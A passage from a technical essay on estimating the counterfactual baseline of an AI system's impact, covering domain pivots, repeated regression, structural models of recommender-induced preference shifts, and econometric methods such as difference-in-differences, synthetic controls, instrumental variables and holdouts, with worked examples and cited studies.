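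### Domain pivots

Boeken and colleagues use this strategy to get round their own impossibility result. With D for deployment, X for the features of a case and Y for the outcome, as before, they look for further variables Z such that

Y ⟂ D | X, Z.

Once an analyst knows X and Z, learning whether the system was on gives no further information about the outcome. The set {X, Z} is then called a domain pivot. In the simplest case, Z is the doctor's choice of treatment, because the score can affect a patient only through what the doctor does.

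Their Proposition 11 then requires two sets of data: X, Z and Y with the system on, and X and Z, but not Y, with the system off. Applied to the baseline, the formula is

E[Y | X, do(D = 0)] = ∫ E[Y | X, Z = z, do(D = 1, Θ = θ)] dP(z | X, do(D = 0)).

The expectation inside the integral comes from the logs. The last term is how often each value of Z occurs without the system. The formula also requires overlap, which here means that every combination of X and Z that occurs without the system must also occur with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if {X, Z} is not a domain pivot, these two sets of data do not identify the baseline.

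Suppose a group of patients all have the same X. With the score on, doctors treat 80% of them. Bad outcomes follow in 10% of treated cases and 50% of untreated ones, for an average of 18%. If the same doctors would treat only 30% without the score, the baseline is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%,

so the score prevents 20 bad outcomes per 100 patients. This calculation uses no outcome from a patient whose doctor lacked the score. Off-policy evaluation needed cases in which the AI stayed silent. Here it is enough that doctors who see its advice sometimes do what they would have done unaided.

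The answer changes if doctors notice something that the records omit. Suppose half of these patients look pale. Treatment cuts the risk from 80% to 20% for pale patients, and from 20% to zero for the others. If doctors with the score treat 80% of both kinds, the logs show the same averages as before, 50% without treatment and 10% with it. But if doctors working alone would give all their treatments to pale patients, the true baseline is 32%, because the treatments go to the patients they help most. The formula still gives 38%. Adding pallor to Z corrects this, but only if someone recorded it. Nobody can tell from the logs whether Z is missing anything, since checking would require outcomes from the world without the system.

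### Repeated regression

When X and Z take many values, Boeken and colleagues estimate the formula with a procedure called repeated regression:

1. Fit a model that predicts Y from X and Z, using the logs made with the system on.
2. Use it to fill in a predicted outcome for every case in the sample without the system, where Z is available but Y is not.
3. Fit a second model that predicts these filled-in outcomes from X alone. If only the overall baseline matters, take their average instead.

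Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues devised the procedure for missing outcomes (*Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, 2023). A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In their main simulated example, which they describe as extreme, repeated regression reduced the mean squared error from 24.07 without a correction to 8.81, close to the 8.03 of the true curve. Across 27,500 other simulated datasets, the average error fell from 3.11 to 2.01, while a model trained on complete data reached 0.98.

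An analyst with real data would struggle to confirm such an improvement. In the main example, the uncorrected model had the smallest error on the cases with recorded outcomes. Its error there was 7.56, lower than the true curve's 7.78, because those cases have the same bias as its training data. Reweighting the test cases requires either known selection probabilities or another model, and a test that treats the filled-in outcomes as true relies on the model that filled them in. Boeken and colleagues therefore consider a random sample with real outcomes much more reliable.

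### When everyone follows the alarm

The patient alarm that Boeken and colleagues use as their running example fails the overlap condition. With the alarm on, every patient with X above ½ gets treatment, and with it off nobody does. The formula for the baseline at X = 0.9 uses outcomes for untreated patients at that value, and the logs contain none.

A polynomial logistic regression still recovers the right curve. It estimates how the risk rises with X from untreated patients in the lower half, then extrapolates to the upper half. This works because the simulated risk follows a logistic curve across both halves. If the untreated risk levelled off at ½ instead, the logs and the fitted curve would be the same, but the curve would be wrong in the upper half.

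With the formula as printed, the lower half contributes 0.22 to the average outcome. The upper half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so without an assumption about the curve's shape, the identified range for the baseline is 0.22 to 0.72. The true value is 0.50, and a curve that levelled off would give 0.47. With the steep curve that the paper's reported averages imply, levelling off would instead reduce the baseline from 0.50 to about 0.28.

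The estimate made before the alarm's launch has a similar gap. Nobody has yet received treatment at that stage, so the records contain no evidence of its effect. Boeken and colleagues report a deployment effect of −0.47 for this stage, but calculating it requires knowing the effect of treatment from another source.

Doctors who sometimes overrule the alarm would supply the missing cases. But they probably overrule it for a reason, such as the patient looking well, and that reason has to be part of Z. The more reliably people obey an AI, the fewer such cases there are.

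### Asking people before advising them

The formula still requires data on what people would do without the AI. Boeken and colleagues suggest hiding the prediction until the doctor has examined the patient and recorded an intended treatment. The doctor then sees the prediction and makes the real decision. The patient still benefits from the system, and the hospital obtains a sample of Z without it.

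Researchers already collect people's answers before showing them an AI's advice in experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common design for this, the judge-advisor system. Its participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's advice and decided again.

Radiologists do the equivalent in "second reader" mode, where they interpret a scan before seeing the software's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung-scan studies, estimates the added reading time at 78 seconds per case, but the result is too uncertain to rule out no increase (p = 0.13).

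The route planner could do the same by asking "Which way would you go?" before it offers a route. Honest answers would add up to 500 cars a day on the lane, not 700, because each driver answers for a day on which everyone else has the planner. The formula adds little in this case, since the stated choice is already the behaviour in question. The formula is more useful when a penalty concerns a consequence of behaviour, such as accidents on the lane. The analyst can then learn from the logs how accidents depend on traffic, and needs only the traffic without the planner.

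An intention recorded today also comes from someone with two years' experience of the AI. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) uses the "natural treatment value", the treatment a person would take if no rule assigned one. For repeated decisions, its definition leaves the effects of earlier assignments in place. A doctor's natural choice in month 24 is therefore the one they would make if the algorithm were switched off after 23 months of use.

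Laurendeau and colleagues also doubt that people will keep giving useful answers. Someone whose choice will not be carried out has little reason to think about it, and may answer less reliably after many disagreements with the algorithm. The researchers propose letting people decide first and handing over to the algorithm later, at a time that depends on the patient's history. The design is meant to improve treatment, but it also records people's intentions while they are still acting on them.

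Evidence on whether long use changes unaided judgement is mixed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of software that points out polyps. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and after adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of a detection were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). The estimate does not adjust for the mix of patients, which had also changed. Its interval is also wide. From a starting rate of 31.9%, it is consistent with a later unaided rate between about 27% and 39%. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez,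 2026) reviews a before-and-after study in which unaided detection of adenomas, a kind of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after routine AI use. Sánchez treats such results as a signal to follow up, because other changes over the same period could explain them.

Expecting advice could also alter a first answer, for instance if a doctor looks less carefully because a second opinion is coming. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Participants could give up a sure gain in the hope that a predictor had foreseen the sacrifice and rewarded it. They did so in 10.6% of cases with no predictor and 26.7% when told that an AI was predicting their choices. The AI gave no advice, so this shows only that an AI's presence can change a decision before the AI has provided any information. A hospital could test the effect of expecting advice directly by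 telling a random half of its doctors that they will get no advice, then comparing their first answers with those of the other half.

### The Lucas critique

If nobody can record unaided choices, an analyst can try to predict them from something more basic. Economists have long argued over what that could be. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised using equations fitted to past behaviour to forecast the effects of a new policy, because people act on what they expect and a new policy changes their expectations. A household may spend much of a tax cut it believes is permanent and save most of a temporary one. An equation fitted to temporary cuts would give a poor forecast for a permanent one, even if it matched past data well.

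The usual response is a structural model, which describes how people make their choices. The analyst estimates parameters that should be invariant to the new policy, meaning that the policy would not change their values, and uses them to recalculate behaviour under that policy. These parameters typically describe preferences and technology.

For the lane, suppose that

P(driver takes the lane) = σ(m − c).

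Here σ is the logistic function from the alarm example, m is the minutes the driver expects to save, and c is the driver's dislike of narrow streets, measured in minutes. If the planner shows a saving of two minutes and c is 2, half the drivers take the lane. Applying that share to a city without the planner would be the mistake Lucas described, because the drivers' expectation came from the planner. If drivers without the planner would expect to save one minute, the share who take the lane under the model is σ(−1), or 27%.

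This requires c to stay the same when the planner is removed. If the target is the world where the planner was never deployed, c must also not have changed when it arrived. Two years of side streets may have made drivers more comfortable with them. If c was 3 before the launch, the share would be σ(−2), or 12%, had the city never had a planner. The 27% would then be correct only for drivers who lose the planner now. An analyst could estimate c separately under two versions of the planner. Different estimates would be evidence that c changes with the planner. Equal estimates would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because switching versions is a smaller change than removing the planner.

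### Inferring preferences from clicks

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply a structural model to recommender systems and build an impact penalty from it. They let preferences change over time, and take as fixed the rule that turns preferences into choices, together with the way preferences respond to what people see. A user with preferences uₜ sees a selection of items and picks item x with probability

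P(x) ∝ (share of x in the selection) × exp(β · xᵀuₜ),

where xᵀuₜ is the item's value to the user and β controls how consistently the user picks valuable items. Logs contain the selections and the picks but not uₜ. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over current preferences, and the formula converts that distribution into a predicted pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the logs. The analyst can then simulate a different recommender by generating a selection, sampling a pick, adding both to the history and repeating.

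Their penalty uses what they call natural preference shifts as its baseline. Ideally, these would be the shifts in someone who has access to all content and can take it all in. Since no such person exists, they substitute a user of a random recommender, and suggest that this approximates having no recommender. This baseline is similar to natural reward evolution, which came later and uses the no-op instead of a random feed.

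The training data were unusually favourable to this baseline. Carroll and colleagues simulated 10,000 users for ten steps each. In half of these histories, the recommender showed the random recommender's exact selection 80% of the time. About 11% (0.8¹⁰) of those 5,000 users, or some 540, would have seen only that selection, providing complete examples of the baseline. In the other half, the recommender drew its selections at random from a list of more concentrated ones. A commercial system that always optimises for engagement would leave no such examples, and the network would have to extrapolate much further.

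They trained recommenders with and without a penalty. The penalised version maximises the sum of three scores, which are the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences (engagement), initial preferences and natural preferences. The second score corresponds to a starting-state baseline and the third to a form of inaction baseline. All the recommenders below plan for long-term reward. "True users" means they were trained with the simulated people themselves, and "learned model" means they were trained with the network's imitation of those people.

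| Training | Engagement | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | True total | Total estimated by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True users, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

With true users, the penalty reduced engagement by 30% and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. An increase was expected, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total. Training on the learned model did almost as well, at 15.52, which is the more informative result.

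The last column shows that the network correctly ranked penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, but overrated the unpenalised ones. For the first recommender in the table, it estimated the natural-preference score at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The size of the estimated effect matters as well as the ranking, because the designer weighs the impact penalty against the task reward. Here the errors made the recommenders that shifted preferences most look safer than they were.

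### Going back to the first interaction

Simulating forward from today starts with users whom the existing recommender has already changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the recommender has already pushed people to an extreme, a forward simulation will miss that effect. They therefore treat it as a separate problem to estimate how a user's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been used from the first interaction. This is close to the distinction between the switched-off and never-deployed worlds, except that they use a random feed instead of no feed.

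Their method uses two networks. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later picks. The second starts from that estimate and simulates the alternative history. No log contains the same person's alternative history, so the second network learns by reconstructing the history that did occur. The estimates were somewhat less accurate than those for the other tasks, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated starting point and to the change of recommender. The first network also estimates only preferences, not the rest of the user's state of mind, such as what the user expects the feed to show.

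Even a perfect simulation would go back only to each person's first logged interaction. Someone who joined a video site last year may already have picked up tastes from friends who had used it for a decade. Because the simulation treats users separately, it counts those tastes as the person's own.

### What simulated users cannot settle

Carroll and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can observe real preferences to check the estimates against. In their simulation, the method worked when choices roughly followed the assumed formula. Using a moderately wrong β did little damage to the estimates, but larger errors did more. The simulation can't show whether real people choose by such a formula, and clicks alone may not be enough to tell. Suppose a user picks one of two equally common videos 73% of the time. The formula fits if β is 1 and the preferred video is worth one unit more,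 and it fits equally well if β is 2 and the difference is half a unit. The estimated shift in preferences, and any penalty based on it, would then differ by a factor of two. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply identical choices. In their simulation, restricting the form of those beliefs was enough to get good estimates.

The simulated users also have to pick something at every step. A real person facing a random feed might close the app, and a person with no feed at all would be doing something else. Carroll and colleagues note that adding a "no choice" option could fix the first problem. The model still couldn't learn from the logs what people do after they leave.

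A platform could test the method on real people by recording the model's predictions of what a random group of users would choose from a random feed, then giving them that feed for several months. Correct predictions would support the model's account of behaviour, though a model that assumed different underlying preferences might predict the same choices. The platform would also have measured behaviour under a random feed directly, so it would need the model mainly for periods longer than the experiment.

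## Can earlier periods or other places stand in?

Some records describe people the AI had not reached, because they date from before its launch or come from places where it wasn't available. Economists use similar records to evaluate training schemes, taxes and laws, since they can't observe what would have happened without the policy either. Each of their standard methods substitutes observed data for that missing outcome and relies on an assumption to justify the substitution. The table gives the results of five methods for the lane, where the true baseline is 700 cars a day and the true impact is 200.

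| Method | What replaces the missing world | Assumption | Baseline | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The lane just before the launch | Nothing else would have changed the count | 600 | 300 |
| Interrupted time series | The lane's earlier trend, extended to today | The trend would have continued | 686 | 214 |
| Difference-in-differences | The lane before the launch, plus the growth on a street in another town | Both streets would have gained the same number of cars | 680 | 220 |
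| Synthetic control | A weighted average of streets in several towns | The average would have kept matching the lane | 690 | 210 |
| Instrumental variable | Days when an outside event cuts use of the planner | The event affects the lane only through the planner | 820 | 80 |

The last figure is so different because it belongs to the switched-off world, where drivers still remember two years of advice.

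### The count before the launch

A before-and-after comparison uses the last count before the launch as the baseline. For the lane, that count is 600, the same as the starting-state baseline, so this method also attributes 100 cars of ordinary growth to the planner.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the number of questions with an accepted answer fell from 212,775 to 157,187, a 26% drop. But the site was already shrinking. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). Some of the 26% drop would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

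The earlier count can also contain effects of the AI if people use it early or anticipate it. If the company let some drivers test the planner before the launch, and 30 of the 600 cars belonged to testers, the unaffected count was 570. Anticipation can lower the earlier figure. A software team that expects a better coding tool next month may put off a large job until it arrives, which makes the tool look more productive than it is. An analyst can avoid both problems by using older data, but that leaves more time for other things to change.

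### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series accounts for steady growth by extending the trend from before the launch. Suppose the lane carried 440, 480, 520, 570 and 600 cars in five yearly counts, the last just before the launch. The best-fitting straight line rises by 41 cars a year and reaches 686 two years later, so the estimated impact is 214. An analyst who used only the last two counts would extend a rise of 30 cars a year, which gives a baseline of 660 and an estimated impact of 240.

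With five counts, the 95% prediction interval for the baseline runs from about 660 to 712. It allows for random scatter around the trend line, but not for the possibility that the trend would have changed, for instance because a nearby factory was about to close.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They analysed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated how often each word should have appeared in 2024 if language models had not changed scientific writing:

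q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0),

where p is the share of a year's abstracts that contain the word and q is the expected share in 2024. A word that was becoming more common keeps rising at the same rate, while one that was becoming rarer stays at its 2022 level. This makes the estimated excess cautious.

The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The share containing at least one of ten common style words, including "crucial" and "notably", was 13.4 points higher than expected. For a separate set of 291 rarer words, the excess was 13.6 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the last two figures and concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model. The true share is probably higher, since an edited abstract may contain none of these words.

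Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted trends to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022 and extended them to the end of 2025. They related the frequency of a word to the share of papers written with AI help, β:

q = (1 − β)h + βm.

Now q is the observed frequency, h is the frequency in texts written without AI, and m is the frequency in texts written with it. Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33% without AI. This gives a lower bound for β of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. An estimate based on large sets of words found signs of AI assistance in 89% of full papers from that month.

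They warn that extending a straight line from pre-ChatGPT data becomes less reliable as time passes. Writers may pick up words from AI text, or avoid words that have come to look artificial. If people writing without AI now used "these" in 38% of abstracts, the lower bound on AI use would fall to 0.12/0.62, or 19%.

Imitation is less of a problem for an impact baseline, which estimates how often "these" would have appeared if language models had never existed. If a scientist picked up the word from a chatbot, that habit is part of the impact, and a trend fitted to the years before ChatGPT correctly leaves it out of the baseline. But the trend also leaves out every change that scientific writing would have gone through after 2022 for other reasons, and the analyst has no later AI-free texts that would show those changes.

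### A street in another town

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate how much would have changed anyway. Suppose a nearby town has no planner, and traffic on a similar street there rose from 500 to 580 cars a day over the same two years. Adding this growth to the lane's earlier count gives

baseline = 600 + (580 − 500) = 680,

impact = 900 − 680 = 220.

The assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the planner, traffic on the two streets would have changed by the same amount, even if the streets carry different amounts of traffic. "The same amount" can mean the same number of cars or the same percentage. The comparison street grew by 16%, and the same percentage growth on the lane would give a baseline of 696 and an impact of 204. At most one of these assumptions can be right, because the streets started at different levels. Studies that analyse the logarithm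 of an outcome assume equal percentages.

The figure of 680 is 20 cars too low. One possible reason is that, without the planner, traffic on the lane would have grown faster than on the comparison street. Another is a spillover. If the planner steered city drivers away from the comparison street, that street might have carried 600 cars without the planner, and the calculation would have given 700. The four counts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct.

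Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and the drop reached about 25% by the end of that period.

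Their figures also allow a rough comparison of methods. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months, a before-and-after drop of 33%. If the earlier decline of 7,000 a year had continued, there would have been about 56,500 weekly posts, and 40,000 is 29% below that. Using the comparison sites as the baseline gives a drop of 25%.

They interpret the 25% drop as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. If it reduced posting there by 10%, the real drop on Stack Overflow was 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 32.5%. This reasoning would fail if the comparison sites had gained users because of ChatGPT, or if their trend would have differed from Stack Overflow's even without ChatGPT. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, is visible in the posting data, though the result held when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

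The comparison soon became unusable. Weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate past May 2023. Capable models had become available in Russia and China, and newer models were much better at mathematics, so the other sites were "no longer valid counterfactuals".

### Programmers without AI

Researchers studying programmers have recently had to find comparison groups when AI use was already common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

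He and colleagues used coworkers at the same company as their no-AI comparison. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The sample had 564 developers, 113 of whom never adopted AI. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.5. Much of that estimate comes from the finding that developers produced more as they accumulated AI use, which could partly reflect productive people using the tools more.

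The comparison removes anything that affected all developers at once, even if AI caused it. After June 2025, for example, 82% of pull requests received an automated review, whether or not their author used AI that month. He and colleagues therefore give only a range for AI's effect on the company's output. AI multiplied output by 2.09 if it caused all of the shared increase, and by about 1.5 if it caused none. Dividing 44.3 by these figures puts the baseline at about 21 to 30 pull requests per developer, provided the estimate of 1.5 is correct.

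Staggered adoption causes a further difficulty because developers who already use AI can end up in the comparison group for later adopters. If the earlier adopters are still improving because of AI, subtracting their improvement hides part of the effect. He and colleagues tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted. The estimated average effect of adoption fell from 42% in their simplest model to 14% with one method and 18% with the other, and neither of the lower estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Only 36 developers worked without AI after the last model release in the study, so there were also few people left to compare with by the end.

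Someone who appears not to use AI may be using it privately, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, took their comparison group from the past. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* also uses the previous year as its comparison. It reports a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no evidence of an effect on Reddit forums about overlapping topics. Comparing the same weeks in two years removes seasonal patterns, such as a quiet December, but not other differences between the years.

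Demirer and colleagues estimate that code-completion tools raised commits, or saved code changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, so an impact penalty based on commits would be six times as large as one based on releases.

The study compares the 2022 adopters with data from 2021, before the first widely used coding assistant went on general sale. It compares people who adopted agents in 2025 with data from 2024, when many programmers already had code completion and chatbots. The estimates for agents therefore measure what agents added to the tools of 2024. The 180% comes from adding results for different people in different years, and no one in the study directly shows what programming in 2025 would have been like without AI.

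### What pre-trend and placebo tests can show

Researchers test their assumptions in two main ways. A pre-trend test checks whether the groups being compared were changing in parallel before the AI arrived. A placebo test applies the method to a case where the effect should be zero, such as a false launch date or a product unrelated to AI. Finding an effect there suggests the method is picking up something other than the AI's effect.

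Kobak and colleagues ran their word analysis on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point, so ordinary changes in fashion are unlikely to explain the 5.2-point excess for "potential". But between 2020 and 2022, words such as "covid" had excesses of up to 6 points, so the method can detect an abrupt change but can't identify its cause. The researchers attributed the 2024 change to language models because almost all the words involved were matters of style, whereas the words that rose during the pandemic were about the pandemic itself.

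As a placebo test, Demirer and colleagues looked at programmers who took out a paid GitHub subscription or started using a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for packaging software. Neither is an AI tool, and they found very small effects. This is evidence against the idea that people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. It doesn't rule out that programmers turn to AI agents in particular when planning an unusually large project.

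Demirer and colleagues also compared their result for code completion, a 36% increase in commits, with randomised experiments. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three such experiments, covering 4,867 developers, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The 36% estimate falls within that interval, but many other estimates would too, and the experiments did not cover the agents of 2025.

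A placebo test can also be too imprecise to reveal much. He and colleagues tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after three real model releases and after an invented one in August 2025. The invented release had an estimated effect of about 9%. Neither that effect nor any of the three real ones was significant, so the test could not be used to distinguish a real release from an invented one.

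Pre-trend tests have a similar weakness. Suppose that before the launch the lane was gaining an estimated five more cars a year than the comparison street, with a standard error of ten. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the yearly gap runs from about −15 to 25 cars. If a gap in that range had continued for two years, the planner's impact could be between about 170 and 250 cars instead of 220.

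Even a perfectly precise pre-trend test could not prove the parallel trends assumption, which is about what would have happened after the launch. If a supermarket opened beside the lane in the same week as the planner, trends on the two streets could have been parallel for ten years and the estimate would still be wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for developers who changed how they worked in the month they adopted AI. For example, splitting work into smaller pull requests would raise the count without producing more code. They checked this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 to 61 lines. Such checks can rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of.

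### Combining several towns

If no single town resembles the city, an analyst can combine several. The synthetic control method gives each comparison place j a weight wⱼ, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average matches the treated place before the launch. The same average afterwards serves as the baseline:

Ŷ(0) = Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ.

Suppose a second town has a street whose traffic rose from 800 to 910 cars. Two-thirds of the first town's 500 cars plus one-third of the second town's 800 makes 600, which matches the lane's earlier count. Today the same weights give ⅔ × 580 + ⅓ × 910 = 690, so the estimated impact is 210 cars. A real analysis would match many months of counts, because almost any pair of streets can be weighted to match a single count. The method assumes that a mixture that followed the lane's traffic closely in the past would have kept doing so.

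Analysts routinely run placebo tests with this method. With 19 comparison towns, the analyst pretends that each in turn received the planner, builds a mixture from the other comparison towns, and records the gap between the town and its mixture. If the planner had no effect and the launch city had been chosen at random, the city's gap would be the largest of the 20 only one time in 20. Companies don't choose cities at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

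Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study by Burtch and others that used a synthetic control for Stack Overflow and found that posting fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a similar drop, but the two studies differ on whether new users posted much less.

A product that launches worldwide on one day leaves no unaffected places to combine. The analyst could use places with few users, but those places may have few users because they are poor or have bad internet connections, and their trends may differ for the same reasons. Places with moderate adoption cause another error because the product has already affected them. If the planner had already added 100 cars to every comparison street, the mixture would include those 100 cars, and the method would estimate an impact of 100 cars when the true impact was 200.

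### Outside events that change exposure

An instrumental variable is something that changes people's exposure to the AI but has no other connection with the outcome. The analyst divides the change in the outcome by the change in exposure. This can work even if no group is completely without the AI.

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses sudden rises in visits to Amazon products to study the "Customers who bought this also bought" list. About 30% of visits to product pages in the paper's data came from clicks on recommendations of all kinds. That figure doesn't show how many of these visits would have happened without the recommendations, because someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

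In nine months of data on 2.1 million users, they found 4,774 traffic shocks to 4,126 products. In a shock, visits rose at least fivefold in a day. They kept the shocks where direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady, because this suggested that interest in those products had not changed. Extra clicks on the recommendations then probably came from more people seeing the list.

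The following invented numbers reproduce Sharma and colleagues' averages. On a normal day, 100 people visit a product page and 12 click on a recommendation. During a shock, 600 people visit and 27 click. The additional 500 visits bring 15 clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the list caused three of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other nine would have happened anyway. They estimated that at least 75% of the clicks would have happened without the list.

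If the same share applies to all recommendations on the site, they caused about 7.5% of visits (a quarter of 30%), an increase of about 8% over the site without recommendations. A randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which Sharma and colleagues cite, found an increase of 5% to 9%. The agreement is encouraging, though the sites were different.

The central assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is that the instrument affects the outcome only by changing exposure. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, viewers may have become interested in his older books too, which would raise clicks on those books for a reason unrelated to the list. Steady direct traffic makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

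The estimate also applies only to the people the shocks brought in. If they were less willing to browse than ordinary visitors, the 3% rate would be too low, and more than a quarter of ordinary clicks could be due to the list. Sharma and colleagues found that shocks brought in more people with a strong interest in the product's category, and that e-books were overrepresented. They also note that their method removes the recommendations from one product at a time. They expect the total effect to be smaller than their estimate, because people would probably search more if Amazon removed recommendations everywhere.

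For the route planner, an outage at one mobile phone company could serve as an instrument. Suppose it cuts off a quarter of drivers for a day, and the lane carries 880 cars instead of 900. Dividing the drop of 20 cars by 0.25 gives an impact of 80 and a baseline of 820. This is correct for the switched-off world only because the example assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of drivers without the planner. On real roads, the first drivers to lose it may respond differently from the last. The outage would also break the exclusion restriction if people without a working phone stayed at home.

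As an AI becomes a fixed part of life, fewer outside events change how much people use it. If an outage affected only 1% of drivers, the analyst would divide the change in traffic by 0.01, so an unrelated change of five cars on the lane would cause an error of 500 cars in the estimated impact.

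## What does a random group without the AI show?

Outside events seldom cut people off from an AI at random, but the company launching the AI can withhold it from a random group, called a holdout. The company chooses these people by lottery before the launch and records what they do afterwards.

Because the holdout is chosen by lottery, it is similar on average to everyone else, even in ways that nobody has recorded. Its members also face the same new factories, fuel prices and roadworks as the AI's users, so the analyst doesn't need to extend a trend from before the launch. For the lane, the holdout shows how drivers behave today without the planner, which is missing from the planner's logs.

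A company can sometimes get a temporary holdout with little extra effort. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run experiments on how AI affects human performance for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. One of them pointed out that companies often release a product in stages anyway. If the company picks at random who gets it first, the people still waiting are a holdout until they get access.

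### What a holdout costs

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose holdouts for medical risk scores, which developers have to retrain as the population changes. Patients in the holdout get no score, and their doctors treat them according to ordinary best practice. The developers then train the next version on these patients' outcomes. The paper compares this strategy with three others:

- keeping the first score indefinitely;
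- retraining on patients who already had a score, which brings in the bias that the alarm example showed;
- using any other method that leaves some error in the scores however many patients it learns from.

Each of these three strategies leads to more bad outcomes than would occur if the score gave every patient's exact risk. With N patients a year, the number of extra bad outcomes grows at least in proportion to N. With a holdout, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3).

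The exponent comes from balancing three kinds of harm. Suppose the developers retrain the score N^(1/3) times a year, each time on a new holdout of N^(1/3) patients. Then N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3) patients go without a score. For everyone else, the score's average squared error from limited training data is proportional to one over the holdout size, so over N patients it adds up to N/N^(1/3) = N^(2/3). The population also changes between versions, which adds another term of the same size because versions are 1/N^(1/3) of a year apart. If we ignore constant factors, a system with a million patients would hold out 100 of them 100 times a year, or 1% in total. A system with 1,000 patients would hold out 10%.

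The proof assumes that risks change gradually, that patients are independent of one another, and that harm is proportional to the squared error of the score. It also assumes that the error keeps shrinking towards zero as the holdout grows. If the model has the wrong form, the error levels off above zero, and the total harm under the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N.

The comparison with other methods is weaker than it looks because the theorem assumes those methods stay biased. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this bias is nearly unavoidable in medicine, where it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a decision. They accept that detailed treatment records might make other methods work, and the domain pivots of Boeken and colleagues are one such method.

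### A holdout for pre-eclampsia

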